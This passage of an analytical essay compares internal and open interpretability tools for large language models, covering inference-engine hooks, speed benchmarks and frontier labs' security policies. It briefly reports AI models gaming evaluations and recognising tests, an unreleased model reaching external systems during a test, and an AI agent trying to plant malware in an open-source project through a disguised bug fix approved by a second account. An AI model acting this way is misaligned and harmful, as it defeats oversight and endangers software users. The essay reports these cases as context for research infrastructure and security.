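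TransformerLens's maintainers had such users in mind. In their funding proposal on Manifund, they wrote that the bridge would accept any PyTorch module once the user had configured one file, whether or not the model was on Hugging Face, and that this would make interpretability research possible in "closed environments". They did not name a lab or say that one had asked for the feature, so the proposal is little evidence of demand, but it does show that they thought their earlier design worked badly for private models.

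Secrecy still makes wrapped models harder to debug. If one gives wrong results, the lab cannot send the failing code to the library's maintainers, so its own engineers have to find the fault in a library they did not write. With an internal tool, they can ask the colleagues who wrote it. For a company with many skilled engineers, this inconvenience is hardly a decisive reason to build its own tools.

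Until 2026, labs could therefore reasonably reject TransformerLens because their architectures were proprietary, at least if the designs were unusual. Since NNsight became available, this has been a weak reason to reject open libraries in general.

### Models that a wrapper cannot reach

NNsight and `TransformerBridge` both attach hooks to PyTorch modules, so a lab that works in JAX would still have to translate its models to PyTorch first, with all the drawbacks of reimplementation. This obstacle would be just as large for a JAX model with a completely public design.

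A private inference engine is a harder case, even when it uses PyTorch. NNsight's support for the open engine vLLM gives an idea of the work involved. An engine like vLLM handles many requests at once and splits individual layers across GPUs, so wrapping the model's modules is only the beginning. The technical documentation of NNsight describes the rest:

1. The researcher's program holds an empty version of the model, with the structure but no weights. NNsight packs up the experiment code and attaches it to the request.
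2. A modified version of vLLM's model runner, the part that executes the model on each GPU, unpacks the code.
3. vLLM keeps the tokens of all current requests in one flat list, so the runner works out which rows belong to which experiment.
4. When an experiment needs a value that several GPUs share, the runner collects all the pieces on every GPU, runs the same code on each, and splits the result up again.
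5. The runner repeats this for the logits and for the choice of the next token, and then returns the saved values.

The fourth step solves the problem of numbering neurons in a sharded layer, because the researcher's code always receives the whole layer.

These steps depend on how the engine schedules requests and divides layers, not on whether the model's architecture is public. The NNsight team could write them because vLLM's code is open. The integration has also needed upkeep. NNsight's release notes for December 2025 describe a complex reworking to support the latest vLLM and layers split across GPUs, and the next release pinned another package to a specific version to keep the combination stable.

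A lab with its own engine, such as Anthropic with its customised inference stack, would have to write an equivalent integration itself. In January 2026 it would have had little guidance, because the chapter on extending NNsight in the library's technical documentation was still marked "coming soon". The integration would do most of what Garcon does. NNsight would add the notebook interface and features such as `.source`, but the lab would have to keep the integration compatible with changes to both NNsight and its own engine, not just the engine.

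## Measured speed and scale: what open tools can run

Anthropic gave scale as its reason for building Garcon in 2021, but open tools can now read and change activations in models with a trillion parameters. Most of that progress came from attaching the tools to public inference engines such as vLLM and SGLang. This is difficult because the techniques that make an engine fast also interfere with hooks.

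### Why fast inference and hooks conflict

An inference engine handles a request in two phases. In prefill, it processes the whole prompt at once. In decode, it generates the answer one token at a time, running a new forward pass for each. Decode is much slower per token because the GPU spends most of its time fetching data from memory.

In *Interpretability Infrastructure at Frontier Scale*, the interpretability company Goodfire describes its work on a very large model and lists four engine optimisations that make it hard to "hook the model and save the tensors".

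One is continuous batching, in which the engine merges requests as they arrive and stores their tokens in one flat list. If three requests contribute 5, 3 and 1 tokens to a forward pass, the neuron values form an array with nine rows. The usual line for the neuron experiment, `neurons[:, :, 123] = 0`, fails because the array has only two dimensions. The obvious fix, `neurons[:, 123] = 0`, runs but changes all three requests, two of which may belong to other people. The line `neurons[5:8, 123] = 0` changes only the second request. However, the row boundaries change whenever a request finishes or a new one joins.

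Engines also split long prompts into chunks. With chunks of 4,096 tokens, a 10,000-token prompt takes three forward passes. Token 9,000 is row 808 of the third chunk, and the software has to join the three sets of activations.

When several GPUs share a layer, each computes a partial result, and the GPUs then add these together. A hook that runs before the addition gets an incomplete activation, while one that runs afterward gets the same complete activation on every GPU and may save eight copies if there are eight GPUs.

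The fourth optimisation is the CUDA graph, a feature of NVIDIA's software. The CPU normally launches each GPU operation separately. During decode the operations are so short that launching them takes a noticeable share of the time, so the engine records the whole sequence once and replays it on the GPU. Python does not run during a replay, so a Python hook would run only during the recording, much like a hook inside a compiled JAX function. The simplest solution is to turn the graphs off and accept slower generation.

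Reading an activation can slightly change the model's output. Inference engines often fuse several operations into one, and a hook between them forces the GPU to write out an intermediate value, possibly at lower precision. *Enabling Performant and Flexible Model-Internal Observability for LLM Inference* (Yu, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) tested this on a small Qwen model running in vLLM. At half precision, reading the attention layers' queries and keys changed the output, while reading the feed-forward layers left it identical to the last bit.

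### How much data one layer produces

Goodfire wanted to train a sparse autoencoder on Kimi K2 Thinking, an open-weight mixture-of-experts model with about a trillion parameters. It needed the residual stream at one layer for 3 billion tokens. Goodfire does not give the width of the stream, but 7,168 numbers is a reasonable assumption for a model of this kind. At two bytes per number:

7,168 × 2 bytes = 14,336 bytes per token

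14,336 bytes × 3 billion tokens ≈ 43 terabytes

Goodfire stored about 33 terabytes after compression, or 11,000 bytes per token. If the assumed width is right, compression saved about 23%.

The model's trillion parameters have little effect on this figure. Llama 3.1 8B has less than a hundredth as many parameters, but its stream of 4,096 numbers would still produce about 25 terabytes, more than half as much. Storing the data from one layer is therefore a similar problem for small and large models. Running the large model fast enough is much harder. At 100 tokens per second, Goodfire's example of a naive speed, 3 billion tokens would take 347 days.

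### Goodfire's fork of SGLang

Goodfire published its solution on 25 February 2026. Its engineers forked SGLang rather than vLLM because they thought it would let them make smaller changes. They avoided two of the four conflicts by limiting what the fork had to do.

First, the engineers prepared all the text in advance, so the model only had to process it (prefill) and never had to generate any (decode). CUDA graphs mainly speed up decode, so the engineers could leave them out while losing little speed. Second, they captured the residual stream just after each feed-forward layer's output is added to it. By then the eight GPUs that share the model have already combined their partial results, so the fork needs no code to do this.

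The remaining problem was getting the data off the GPU without making the model wait:

1. During the forward pass, the GPU copies the activation into a reserved buffer in its own memory, which is fast.
2. The program adds a short record to a queue, saying where the copy is and which tokens it covers.
3. A separate thread waits until the copy is complete and moves it to the CPU's memory.
4. Another thread separates the flat list into its original texts, labels the chunks so that later programs can join them, compresses the data and writes it to disk.

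With this running, one node of eight GPUs processed 14,000 tokens per second. Ten nodes processed 140,000, enough to process 3 billion tokens in just under six hours. Goodfire estimates that a more naive approach on the same hardware would have taken closer to a week.

At 14,000 tokens per second, each node produces only about 200 megabytes of activations per second before compression, a rate that a single solid-state drive can handle. The gain came mostly from keeping the GPUs busy. Collecting activations from every layer of a 60-layer model of this width would produce 12 gigabytes per second on each node and about 2.6 petabytes in total. Anthropic's cross-layer transcoders need data on that scale, and Goodfire's figures don't show that its fork could supply it.

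Goodfire later built steering on top of the same fork, so its researchers can strengthen or weaken a feature while Kimi K2 Thinking is reasoning. The fork therefore supports interventions as well as reading the model's internals.

Goodfire had worked on a model of comparable size before Kimi. For *Under the Hood of a Reasoning Model* (2025), it used its "custom inference engine" to train sparse autoencoders on DeepSeek R1, which has 671 billion parameters. For Kimi, it modified a public engine instead.

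### Comparisons on small models

The earliest of the published benchmarks found hardly any difference between open libraries. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues compared their own library, NNsight, with TransformerLens and two other PyTorch libraries, baukit and pyvene. They measured how long each took to load a model and to perform activation patching, which replaces an activation with its value on another text. The test used one batch of 32 short examples on a machine with four H100 GPUs. The results in seconds were:

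| Library | Loading GPT-2 XL | Loading Llama 3.1 8B | Patching GPT-2 XL | Patching Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| baukit | 3.1 | 4.5 | 0.07 | 0.35 |
| pyvene | 3.1 | 5.7 | 0.07 | 0.35 |
| TransformerLens | 9.0 | 20.6 | 0.21 | 0.33 |
| NNsight | 3.5 | 6.0 | 0.07 | 0.34 |

TransformerLens took about three times as long to load a model, probably because it converted the weights to its own format. It was also slower at patching GPT-2 XL, but not at patching the larger models. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues conclude that researchers should choose between these libraries by features and convenience. All four ran the model as ordinary PyTorch code, so one would expect similar speeds. The benchmark does not compare any of them with an inference engine, and its largest model had 8.5 billion parameters.

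The same team also compared running NNsight locally with sending experiments to NDIF, its remote service, using Meta's older OPT models. NDIF keeps its models loaded, so researchers don't have to wait for the weights to load, but each experiment has a roughly constant communication delay. For patching, the remote service was faster for models with about 3 billion parameters or more. Anthropic's researchers kept Garcon servers running for a similar reason.

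Most outside researchers also studied small models. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues examined 184 interpretability papers and looked up the MMLU score of the largest open-weight model in each. MMLU is a multiple-choice exam on which guessing scores 25%. Of the papers published since February 2023, 60.6% used models that scored below 40%, although much better open-weight models were available by the end of that period. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues suspect that engineering obstacles were part of the reason. Developers of open libraries were under little pressure to support very large models while most of their users worked on small ones.

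### What hooks cost

Yu and colleagues at the University of Maryland offer the most detailed measurements of how much hooks slow a model down. They made these measurements to promote their own tool, DMI-Lib, so the comparison is not neutral, but it separates several sources of overhead that other benchmarks combine.

Their main test ran 500 requests on an H100 GPU, using Qwen3 models with 4 and 14 billion parameters and Llama 3.1 8B. The baseline was Hugging Face's Transformers library with nobody reading activations. Each tool then had to copy activations to the CPU's memory. With seven access points per layer, the average overheads were:

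| Tool | Average overhead | Range |
|---|---|---|
| DMI-Lib | 3.6% | 0.4–6.8% |
| Plain PyTorch hooks | 46.9% | 34.0–59.8% |
| NNsight | 62.3% | 54.1–71.2% |

NNsight relies on PyTorch hooks, so most of its overhead probably comes from the hooks and copying rather than its own code. It also ran out of memory on the 14-billion-parameter model with batches of 64.

DMI-Lib avoids most of the overhead in much the same way as Goodfire's fork. It copies activations to a buffer on the GPU, and a separate thread moves them to the CPU. Its access points are native GPU operations instead of Python functions, so the engine can record them in a CUDA graph. When several GPUs share a layer, each saves and labels its part of the activations, and the researcher joins the parts later.

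The speed of the connection between GPU and CPU limits every design. In a deliberately extreme test, Yu and colleagues turned on all 325 access points, including the attention patterns, during prefill. The overhead was 575% to 726%, compared with 13% to 32% for a small selection of access points. Elhage and colleagues faced the same limit when they decided that Garcon should save only what a researcher asks for.

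Tools that attach to a fast inference engine can also be slow. *vLLM Hook v0* (2026) describes an IBM plug-in for vLLM that can read or alter selected activations. Yu and colleagues configured it to save the residual stream at every layer while vLLM served live requests. Even at one request per second, the first token took 10 to 15 times as long as with vLLM alone, and each later token took 5 to 8 times as long. The plug-in copied each activation to the CPU before the model could continue, and it prevented vLLM from using CUDA graphs.

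These results describe versions from the first half of 2026. vLLM has since added its own way of saving hidden states, as DMI-Lib's project page, *DMI* (2026), acknowledges. *DMI* reports that DMI-Lib captures about 13 times more data per token with 15 to 17 times less overhead, in a test its developers designed. DMI-Lib is still a research preview that supports only a few model families and doesn't yet offer interventions.

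### vLLM-Lens and the first trillion-parameter tests

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced AI models, publishes vLLM-Lens, a plug-in for vLLM. Its developers wanted to study large models because some behaviour seems to appear only in them. They cite Read and colleagues (2026), who found that GLM-5, with about 750 billion parameters, gamed its evaluations, and that Kimi K2.5, with a trillion, could recognise when it was being tested. Smaller models did not show either behaviour.

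According to its package page, Cooney's *vLLM-lens* (2026) handles continuous batching by using vLLM's table of where each request starts in the flat list. This lets the plug-in apply an intervention only to the rows of the targeted request. When several GPUs share a layer, it makes changes on all of them but saves activations from only one, because the copies are identical once the partial results have been added.

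For a single-machine benchmark, the developers generated 1,000 answers with OPT-30B and saved the residual stream at one layer for every token. vLLM-Lens was faster than each alternative by these factors:

- 8.1 compared with Hugging Face's Transformers
- 10.6 compared with NNsight's vLLM integration, version 0.6.3
- 44.8 compared with TransformerLens

vLLM-Lens was about 20% slower than vLLM without any reading of activations. Its developers used default settings for every library. If a library did not choose a batch size automatically, they started at 512 and halved it until the model fitted in memory. They ran everything on Isambard, the British computing cluster where they had tuned vLLM-Lens, and warn that this may favour their tool.

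The NNsight result is odd because a library running on vLLM should not be slower than plain Transformers. This suggests a fault in how version 0.6.3 handled activations more than a limit of its design. The developers later tried an unreleased NNsight update, and the results support this explanation. The update matched vLLM-Lens on one GPU, although it was still 1.9 times slower on four GPUs that shared each layer. NNsight had reached version 0.8.4 by late November 2026, so the factor of 10.6 is weak evidence of the current library's speed.

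The 20% slowdown is not directly comparable with the very different results for IBM's plug-in. The OPT-30B test saved one layer and measured the time for a large batch, while Yu and colleagues saved every layer and measured how long individual users waited. The 20% figure is therefore not a good estimate of the slowdown for a researcher who needs every layer.

The developers' second test is more relevant to scale. They ran three lie-detection probes on 371 examples, using a cluster with four H100 GPUs per node.

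| Model | Parameters (billions) | GPUs | Time (minutes:seconds) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | 27 | 2 | 1:58 |
| GPT OSS 120B | 120 | 4 | 1:56 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 671 | 16 | 3:22 |
| GLM 5 | 745 | 20 | 5:43 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 1,000 | 16 | 4:26 |

Kimi K2.5 has 37 times as many parameters as Gemma 3 27B but used only about 18 times as much GPU time, presumably because it is a mixture-of-experts model. The four-and-a-half-minute run is the clearest evidence that an open tool can run a trillion-parameter model at a practical speed. NNsight has no comparable figure because its vLLM version ran out of memory in multi-node tests with more than 100 examples.

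vLLM-Lens achieves this by doing less. At launch it could read and change only the residual stream, so it could not run the neuron experiment without changes to its source code. Cooney recommends NNsight or TransformerLens to people who need more flexibility, though he expects that AI coding agents could add further hooks fairly easily. The developers have also said that they are working on an interface in the style of Garcon.

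### interp-engine

Neuronpedia, a public website for exploring the features inside language models, released a more flexible tool on 31 August 2026. *Introducing: interp-engine* (Lin, 2026) describes an engine that runs on vLLM by default and offers 34 standard access points where researchers can read and write. These points have the same names in every supported architecture. Neuronpedia runs its website on the engine, so it has to work reliably for many users.

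Lin reports two speed comparisons with Transformers, both on the open-weight model DeepSeek V4 Flash. interp-engine had more than 40 times the throughput, and in a demonstration of one interpretability method it completed a generation about 7 times faster with the same output. The throughput gain is probably larger because it comes from handling many requests at once, where vLLM has its greatest advantage. A speedup of about 7 times is more realistic for a researcher waiting for one answer. Both figures come from the tool's developer, and the hardware and settings are in a separate results file, not in the announcement.

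Transformers is also an easy baseline to beat. vLLM-Lens was 8.1 times faster than Transformers on OPT-30B, so comparing interp-engine with vLLM-Lens would be more informative about either tool than another comparison with Transformers.

Lin's team checked the outputs for more than 50 models against Transformers and other interpretability software, and found incorrect results in several other engines. Such testing matters more for engine-based tools than for simple hooks, because software that matches a row to the wrong request can return normal-looking activations from the wrong text.

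### How far the scale argument still holds

In 2021, scale was a strong reason to write an internal tool. That reason was somewhat weaker by 2024, when Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues described how NDIF splits Llama 3.1 405B across GPUs and ran a pilot with outside users. But large models were still hard to study in 2025. Goodfire used its own engine for DeepSeek R1 that year, and NNsight's vLLM integration didn't support layers split across GPUs until December.

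The argument became much weaker in 2026. Within about six months, Goodfire, the UK AI Security Institute and Neuronpedia all showed they could study very large open-weight models by building on vLLM or SGLang, so a lab can no longer say that public software is unable to read or steer a trillion-parameter model.

The published interpretability tests stop at about a trillion parameters. Frontier labs don't publish the sizes of their leading models, and some may be much larger. The public engines have kept up with the largest open-weight models. vLLM supported the 2.4-trillion-parameter Qwen3.8 on the day of its release. The interpretability plug-ins rely on the engine to distribute the model, so a model twice as large as the largest one tested should mostly require more GPUs.

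The lack of gradients is a more serious gap. The tools that reach a trillion parameters run on inference engines, which only run models forwards, so they can't provide the gradient estimates that Garcon could. A lab can get gradients from its training software, but an open library would have to connect to that software too.

New architectures cause problems even for the public engines. LMSYS (2026), the organisation behind SGLang, described in July how its developers supported Kimi K3 on release day. K3 carries a collection of earlier attention outputs through the whole model. SGLang's standard layer code did not support this, so the developers had to write special versions of some parts. A tool that saves only the residual stream could miss information that K3 passes between layers through this collection. The largest models often have new designs, so a lab may face problems of scale and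 architecture at once.

The engines also change quickly. *Keeping vLLM Production Quality* (Luu, 2026) counts 1,918 changes to vLLM's main code in June 2026, about 64 a day. vLLM's *Model Runner V2* describes how the developers rewrote the model runner that same year. NNsight's integration modifies this component. Plug-in developers have to keep up with these changes or limit their users to an old version of vLLM.

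How useful the new tools are to a frontier lab depends mainly on which inference engine it uses. vLLM and SGLang solved the problem of running a huge model, and the interpretability developers added access to activations. A lab that runs its models on vLLM could adopt vLLM-Lens or interp-engine with moderate effort. A lab with a private engine would still have to write the code that connects the tools to it.

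Anthropic's customised inference stack could be a modified public engine or one the company wrote itself. A lab no longer needs a private engine just for speed, at least for open-weight models. According to a post by vLLM's developers, the cloud company DigitalOcean used vLLM to serve Qwen 3.5 397B and ranked first among 12 providers in an independent comparison. But a lab that already has a fast private engine would not replace it just to make an interpretability library work. That can be a good reason to keep an internal interpretability tool, even though open tools now run models of similar size.

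## What security policies rule out, and what they leave open

A lab may refuse to install an open tool for security reasons even if the tool works with its inference engine. Using an outside tool can mean sending weights or activations to an outside service, running outside code next to the weights, or revealing the model's architecture in a public adapter or bug report. Judging mainly by Anthropic's published rules, a lab has strong reasons to refuse outside services, but it can accept outside code after checking it and can usually avoid revealing an architecture.

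### What the labs have committed to

These policies mainly protect the model's weights. Someone who steals them can run the model without the lab's monitoring, and Google DeepMind (2025) notes that access to weights also makes it possible to remove most safeguards.

The labs tie their security measures to what a model can do. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (version 3.1, 2026) defines capability levels at which a model could cause severe harm, and since February 2025 the company has recommended matching security levels. *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an outside commentary, welcomes a new, stricter "Security Level 2+". Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (April 2025), high capability in biology, cyberattacks or AI self-improvement triggers security controls, according to the commentary *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance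 Framework* (May 2026) has a separate section on security risks.

*OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (eWeek, August 2026) reported that OpenAI was rewriting its safety framework. The company was also tightening isolation, network access and permissions across its research systems after an unreleased model reached external systems during an internal test.

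Anthropic describes individual controls, which makes it possible to check them against a particular tool. In its risk report of February 2026, Anthropic lists ten, and five of them matter here:

- A second employee must approve any access to the weights.
- Network limits slow the flow of data out of sensitive environments.
- Cloud settings stop anyone from writing weights to storage outside the company's security perimeter.
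- Only approved software can run on employees' devices.
- Sensitive systems reject requests from unapproved network locations, even with valid credentials.

A security blogger's summary, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), found the same ten controls in the next risk report. Anthropic had redacted caveats on six of them, so some probably have exceptions that outsiders can't see.

The rule requiring a second employee's approval applies to people, so it affects researchers the same way whether they use Garcon or NNsight. The other controls matter more for the choice between the two tools.

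### Sending weights or activations to an outside service

NDIF, the remote service for NNsight, runs models on its own servers. To study Claude there, Anthropic would have to upload the weights, and its storage controls should block that. Its limits on outbound data are another obstacle. A trillion-parameter model takes up about 2 terabytes at two bytes per parameter. At a hypothetical limit of 1 megabyte per second, the upload would take 23 days.

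Anthropic's model weights do leave its own buildings, because the company sells Claude through the cloud platforms of Amazon, Google and Microsoft. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) requires outside partners to have equivalent security, including code review by several people, audit logs and protection against insiders. A shared research service could in principle meet these requirements, but the effort would be hard to justify when the lab can install NNsight on its own machines.

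Sending only activations looks safer, but they can reveal the weights. The output of a feed-forward layer is a weighted sum of its neurons' rows, so each token gives one equation for the unknown rows. Take a layer with two neurons and one output number. If neuron values of 1 and 2 give an output of 8, and values of 3 and 1 give 9, then

w₁ + 2w₂ = 8

3w₁ + w₂ = 9

and the weights must be 2 and 3. A layer with 16,384 neurons needs at least 16,384 tokens, roughly the length of a long essay. With a residual stream of 4,096 numbers, the neuron values and outputs would come to about 670 megabytes. Rounding would make the result approximate, and neurons that always vary together would require more text. Still, a service that receives both sets of activations could reconstruct most of the matrix.

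Activation harvesting produces far more data than this. Goodfire's 33 terabytes of compressed activations from one layer of Kimi K2 Thinking are about 16 times the size of a trillion-parameter model's weights. Sending them at the same 1 megabyte per second would take over a year.

Outside companies have already been a weak point in Anthropic's security. In April 2026, according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report*, contractors at data-labelling companies got hold of an API key through a security hole in a platform for collecting data. For about two weeks, they could use it to reach several models, including Claude Mythos Preview. They did not get any model weights, but a key to a service for reading a model's internals would have exposed much more.

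### Running outside code next to the weights

Anthropic lists supply-chain attacks, such as compromised software libraries, among six main ways attackers might reach its model weights. Its defences include scanning dependencies, verifying packages and requiring extra review of some code changes. Its policy updates page (Anthropic, 2026) still lists non-binding plans from October 2024 to keep an inventory of all its software and scan every incoming package.

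The current version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), 3.4, includes recommendations for the whole industry and suggests "centralized controls on third-party applications and software updates" as one precaution against theft. Anthropic expects to meet the standard that this precaution supports, but does not guarantee that it will. None of these measures bans outside libraries, and scanning incoming packages only makes sense if the company installs some.

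This risk affects even very popular software. In December 2022, an attacker compromised the nightly builds of PyTorch, which are test versions for people who want new features early. The builds depended on the package `torchtriton`, which PyTorch's developers kept on their own server. The attacker uploaded a malicious package with the same name to PyPI, and pip, Python's standard installer, installed that one instead. According to the developers' notice, this affected people who installed the Linux nightly builds with pip between 25 and 30 December.

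When a program imported the package, the malware collected environment variables, files from the user's home directory and SSH keys, which give access to other computers. It sent them out through DNS, the system computers use to look up internet addresses. A limit on outbound data would have done little to stop this, because a key is only a few kilobytes. Anthropic's rule about network locations is more relevant, since it aims to make stolen credentials useless on an attacker's own machines.

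Companies usually combine several defences against such attacks:

| Defence | What the lab does | Likely effect on the `torchtriton` attack |
|---|---|---|
| Pinned versions | Records the version and a digital fingerprint of each approved package file, and installs nothing else | The fingerprint does not match, so the installation fails |
| Internal copy | Keeps approved packages on its own server and stops pip from using PyPI | pip never finds the attacker's package |
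| Code review | Reads each new version before approving it | A reviewer may spot the malware, but it was in a compiled program, which is hard to read |

Pinning a version does not help if that version was already malicious when the lab approved it, so somebody still has to check it. A lab has to do all this for PyTorch anyway, but an interpretability library adds more code to check, initially and with each update. vLLM-Lens, for example, depends on the fast-changing vLLM, so a lab that doesn't already use vLLM would have to check both. The lab could stay on an old version, but then it might miss security fixes and support for new models.

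Interpretability libraries also have far fewer users and maintainers than PyTorch, so a malicious change might go unnoticed for longer. AI may make such attacks more common. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report*, the UK AI Security Institute ran a hacking challenge 122 times in July 2026 with several models that had internet access. In ten runs, the models acted against real targets. In the most serious case, an AI agent tried to attack an open-source project by submitting a genuine bug fix that contained hidden malware, then using a second account to approve the change.

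AI also reduces the work of checking code. Anthropic already uses Claude to help review routine code changes, and a lab could review an interpretability library the same way. People would still need to judge the results, especially for code that runs beside the weights.

### Revealing an architecture

Anthropic treats a model's architecture and size as confidential. Its Responsible Scaling Policy allows outside reviewers to read risk reports with few redactions, but they may not disclose these details. Anthropic presumably wouldn't let an employee publish an adapter for Claude either.

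A bug report can reveal similar information by accident. If the report includes a library error about an array of width 7,168 not fitting one of width 4,096, anyone who reads it learns something about the model. Engineers can often avoid this by reproducing the bug on an open-weight model, or on a small model with random weights and the same kind of layer.

None of this prevents a lab from using an open library privately and keeping any adapter to itself.

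### Trusting the researcher or restricting the experiment

A lab that installs an open library on its own servers still has to decide what researchers may run there. Garcon uses cloudpickle to accept any function a colleague sends, and such a function can do much more than change a neuron:

```python
def zero_neuron(save_ctx, tensor):
    save_ctx.files = os.listdir("/")
    tensor[:, :, 123] = 0
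    return tensor
```

This code runs the usual experiment and also saves a list of files on the server, which the researcher can then fetch. Other code could copy the weights. That risk may be acceptable for a small team whose members already have access to the weights, and allowing researchers to run their own code lets them write any analysis they like.

NDIF was harder to secure because strangers share its models. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues therefore designed it to accept an intervention graph instead of arbitrary code. The server runs only the operations it supports, so a user cannot request a list of files. If the server processes several users' texts together, it must also give each experiment only its own rows of the activations.

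NNsight stopped recording graphs in version 0.5, so its format no longer limits what an experiment can do. A service that runs strangers' code now needs other protections, such as a list of permitted imports and a separate process without network access for each user. A lab that installed a recent version for its own staff would face much the same risk as it would with Garcon.

The older design might suit a lab's security team better than Garcon does. In its October 2024 plans, Anthropic wanted to give researchers "robust, user-friendly tooling without direct access to model weights", but Garcon let users fetch parameters by name. A restricted graph could omit this operation, although the server would also have to limit which activations users could save, since these can reveal weights. Researchers would have to accept the graph's limits on ordinary Python code.

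Insider risk will probably matter more as models improve. For models that can automate AI research, Anthropic recommends that developers prevent even malicious employees with the highest level of access from causing catastrophic harm. It says this requires accounting for internal tools that are less restricted than the company's products. An interpretability server is one such tool, because a researcher who can change activations might be able to weaken a model's refusals. A lab would have to control this ability as carefully in a tool it built itself as in an open library.

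### How far security explains internal tools

Labs already run public code such as PyTorch and JAX alongside their model weights, and even Garcon, Anthropic's internal interpretability tool, relied on a public package. A lab that accepts PyTorch despite the 2022 attack on it can't consistently reject an interpretability library just because outsiders wrote it.

A lab can reasonably be stricter about an interpretability library than about PyTorch, because replacing PyTorch would be an enormous project, while a tool like Garcon is small. If the lab has to write most of the connecting code anyway, writing the rest takes little extra work and removes an outside dependency. Security is therefore a more convincing reason to build in-house when combined with the work of connecting a library to private systems than it is alone.

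Security is also a weaker reason to avoid open libraries on small models. Anthropic applies its stronger "ASL-3" protections to its more capable models, and Claude Haiku 4.5 does not require them. The company's small research models are presumably less sensitive still. A lab could therefore allow open libraries on small models and ban them on its largest ones. We would expect the same pattern if scale were the main reason, so the two explanations are harder to tell apart than if labs applied a single security rule to every model.

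Outside software may soon become harder to use at Anthropic. *Previous goals* (Anthropic, 2026) describes a project to test how the company's research would work under extreme security, with isolated networks and only limited remote connections. In May 2026, the company doubted that isolated networks would be feasible within one or two years. By October, it had built prototypes to measure how much productivity would be lost, and it planned to deploy inference systems in isolated environments "in the near future" (Anthropic, 2026).

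An open library can run in an isolated environment, but staff can't use pip to download it or its updates from the internet. They would have to bring in each version through an approved route, along with local copies of any models or settings the library normally fetches from Hugging Face. Updates to an internal tool developed outside the environment would also have to be transferred in, but the lab's engineers would control how often the tool changed.

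Anthropic has also built a prototype that checks whether outputs come from a specific set of weights. An intervention can change a model's output without changing its weights, so this check might flag a legitimate experiment as tampering. The interpretability tool may then have to send the checking system a record of its changes. Anthropic's engineers could add this feature to an internal tool or to a private copy of an open library, but the library's maintainers could not add it without access to the checking system.

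## Which tools labs have used and released

Security rules show which tools labs could use, but labs' papers and published code are more direct evidence of which ones they have used. This record has large gaps because labs publish only part of their research, and a paper may credit "infrastructure" without naming any software. A library's absence from these sources therefore does not show that nobody used it. Named dependencies are better evidence, but most come from work on open-weight models, where all four explanations predict that labs would use open software.

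### Anthropic's circuit-tracer

In May 2025, Anthropic released a library that applies the method of Ameisen and colleagues to open-weight models. According to Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025), two participants in its Fellows program, Michael Hanna and Mateusz Piotrowski, wrote the library. Their mentors were Emmanuel Ameisen and Jack Lindsey, who had developed the method on Anthropic's own models.

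The library draws an attribution graph, a diagram of the features that led a model to its next token. It needs a transcoder (a sparse imitation) for each feed-forward layer in the model. Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues (2025), in *circuit-tracer*, describe the calculation:

1. The program runs the model on a text and records which features are active.
2. It freezes the non-linear parts, such as the attention patterns, at the values they had on that text. Each feature's input is then a simple weighted sum of earlier features.
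3. One backward pass from a feature's input gives the exact direct effect of every earlier feature on it.
4. The program repeats this for the other features and for the most likely next tokens, then removes the connections with little influence.

If an earlier feature has a strength of 2 and each unit of strength adds 0.3 to a later feature's input, the connection between them has a weight of 0.6. An older method switched off each feature in turn, which took one forward pass per feature.

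*Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) applied the library to Qwen 3 models. Each graph took from a few seconds for the 0.6-billion-parameter model to a minute or two for the 14-billion-parameter one. Long texts activate many features, so the table of effects can become too large for memory. The paper limited it to the 7,500 most influential features, which still leaves about 56 million pairs.

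Researchers can then test a graph by changing its features. This code sets feature 3829 in layer 8 to 5.0 at one token:

```python
interventions = [(8, 3, 3829, 5.0)]    # layer, token, feature, value
new_logits, new_activations = model.feature_intervention(text, interventions)
```

In one demonstration, Hanna and colleagues asked Gemma 2 2B for the capital of the state containing Dallas. The model gave "Austin" a probability of 44%, and its graph included features for Texas. When they multiplied the Texas features by −4 and raised the California features to ten times their original strength, "Sacramento" became the most likely answer at 30%, while "Austin" fell to 9%.

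By default, circuit-tracer's model object is a modified `HookedTransformer` from TransformerLens, so researchers can also use TransformerLens's ordinary hooks on it. They can instead choose NNsight, which supports more models, but Hanna and colleagues describe that version as slower and experimental. Two Anthropic researchers co-wrote circuit-tracer, which depends on both of the leading open tools, so it is unlikely that the company avoids them because it considers them poor software.

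Anthropic's method now exists in two versions, an internal one for Claude and a public one for open-weight models. The public version is designed for models that fit entirely on one GPU, but the transcoders can be much larger than the model they explain. The largest set for Gemma 2 2B has about 2.5 million features, each with a separate output direction for its own layer and every later one. With 26 layers and a residual stream of 2,304 numbers, these directions contain about 78 billion numbers, roughly 30 times the model's parameter count. The library keeps them on disk and loads them as needed.

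Relying on open libraries also has the drawback that tools must adapt when the libraries change. TransformerLens is phasing out `HookedTransformer`, so circuit-tracer's maintainers will eventually have to change their default version. Circuit-tracer already supports Gemma 3 only through NNsight, according to its PyPI page.

The package on that page also shows a security problem, because it comes from another developer's fork and not from the repository that Hanna and colleagues link to in their paper. There is no sign that the fork is harmful, but a lab that had reviewed the original code would get different code by running `pip install circuit-tracer`.

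### Google DeepMind's Gemma Scope

Some of circuit-tracer's transcoders come from Gemma Scope, Google DeepMind's release of trained autoencoders and transcoders, which does not include the software used to train them. Lieberum and colleagues released these models to help outside researchers, who could not easily build on earlier autoencoders for proprietary models.

Gemma Scope used more than a fifth of the computing power used to train GPT-3. Lieberum and colleagues stored activations on disk because they calculated that keeping them for 10 to 100 days was typically at least ten times cheaper than generating them again. Activations for eight billion tokens from one point in one layer of Gemma 2 9B took up about 100 tebibytes. Training one autoencoder without delays meant reading more than a gibibyte per second from disk, so the team needed shared servers.

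The best design depends on a company's disks, chips and network. Lieberum and colleagues note that a team without enough fast storage would do better to generate activations during training.

Trained autoencoders are much easier to share than the tools that produce them. An autoencoder consists of a few matrices and a simple formula, so researchers can load the ones in Gemma Scope in PyTorch even though Google DeepMind trained them on TPUs. In December 2025, the company released Gemma Scope 2 for the Gemma 3 models.

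### OpenAI and framework lock-in

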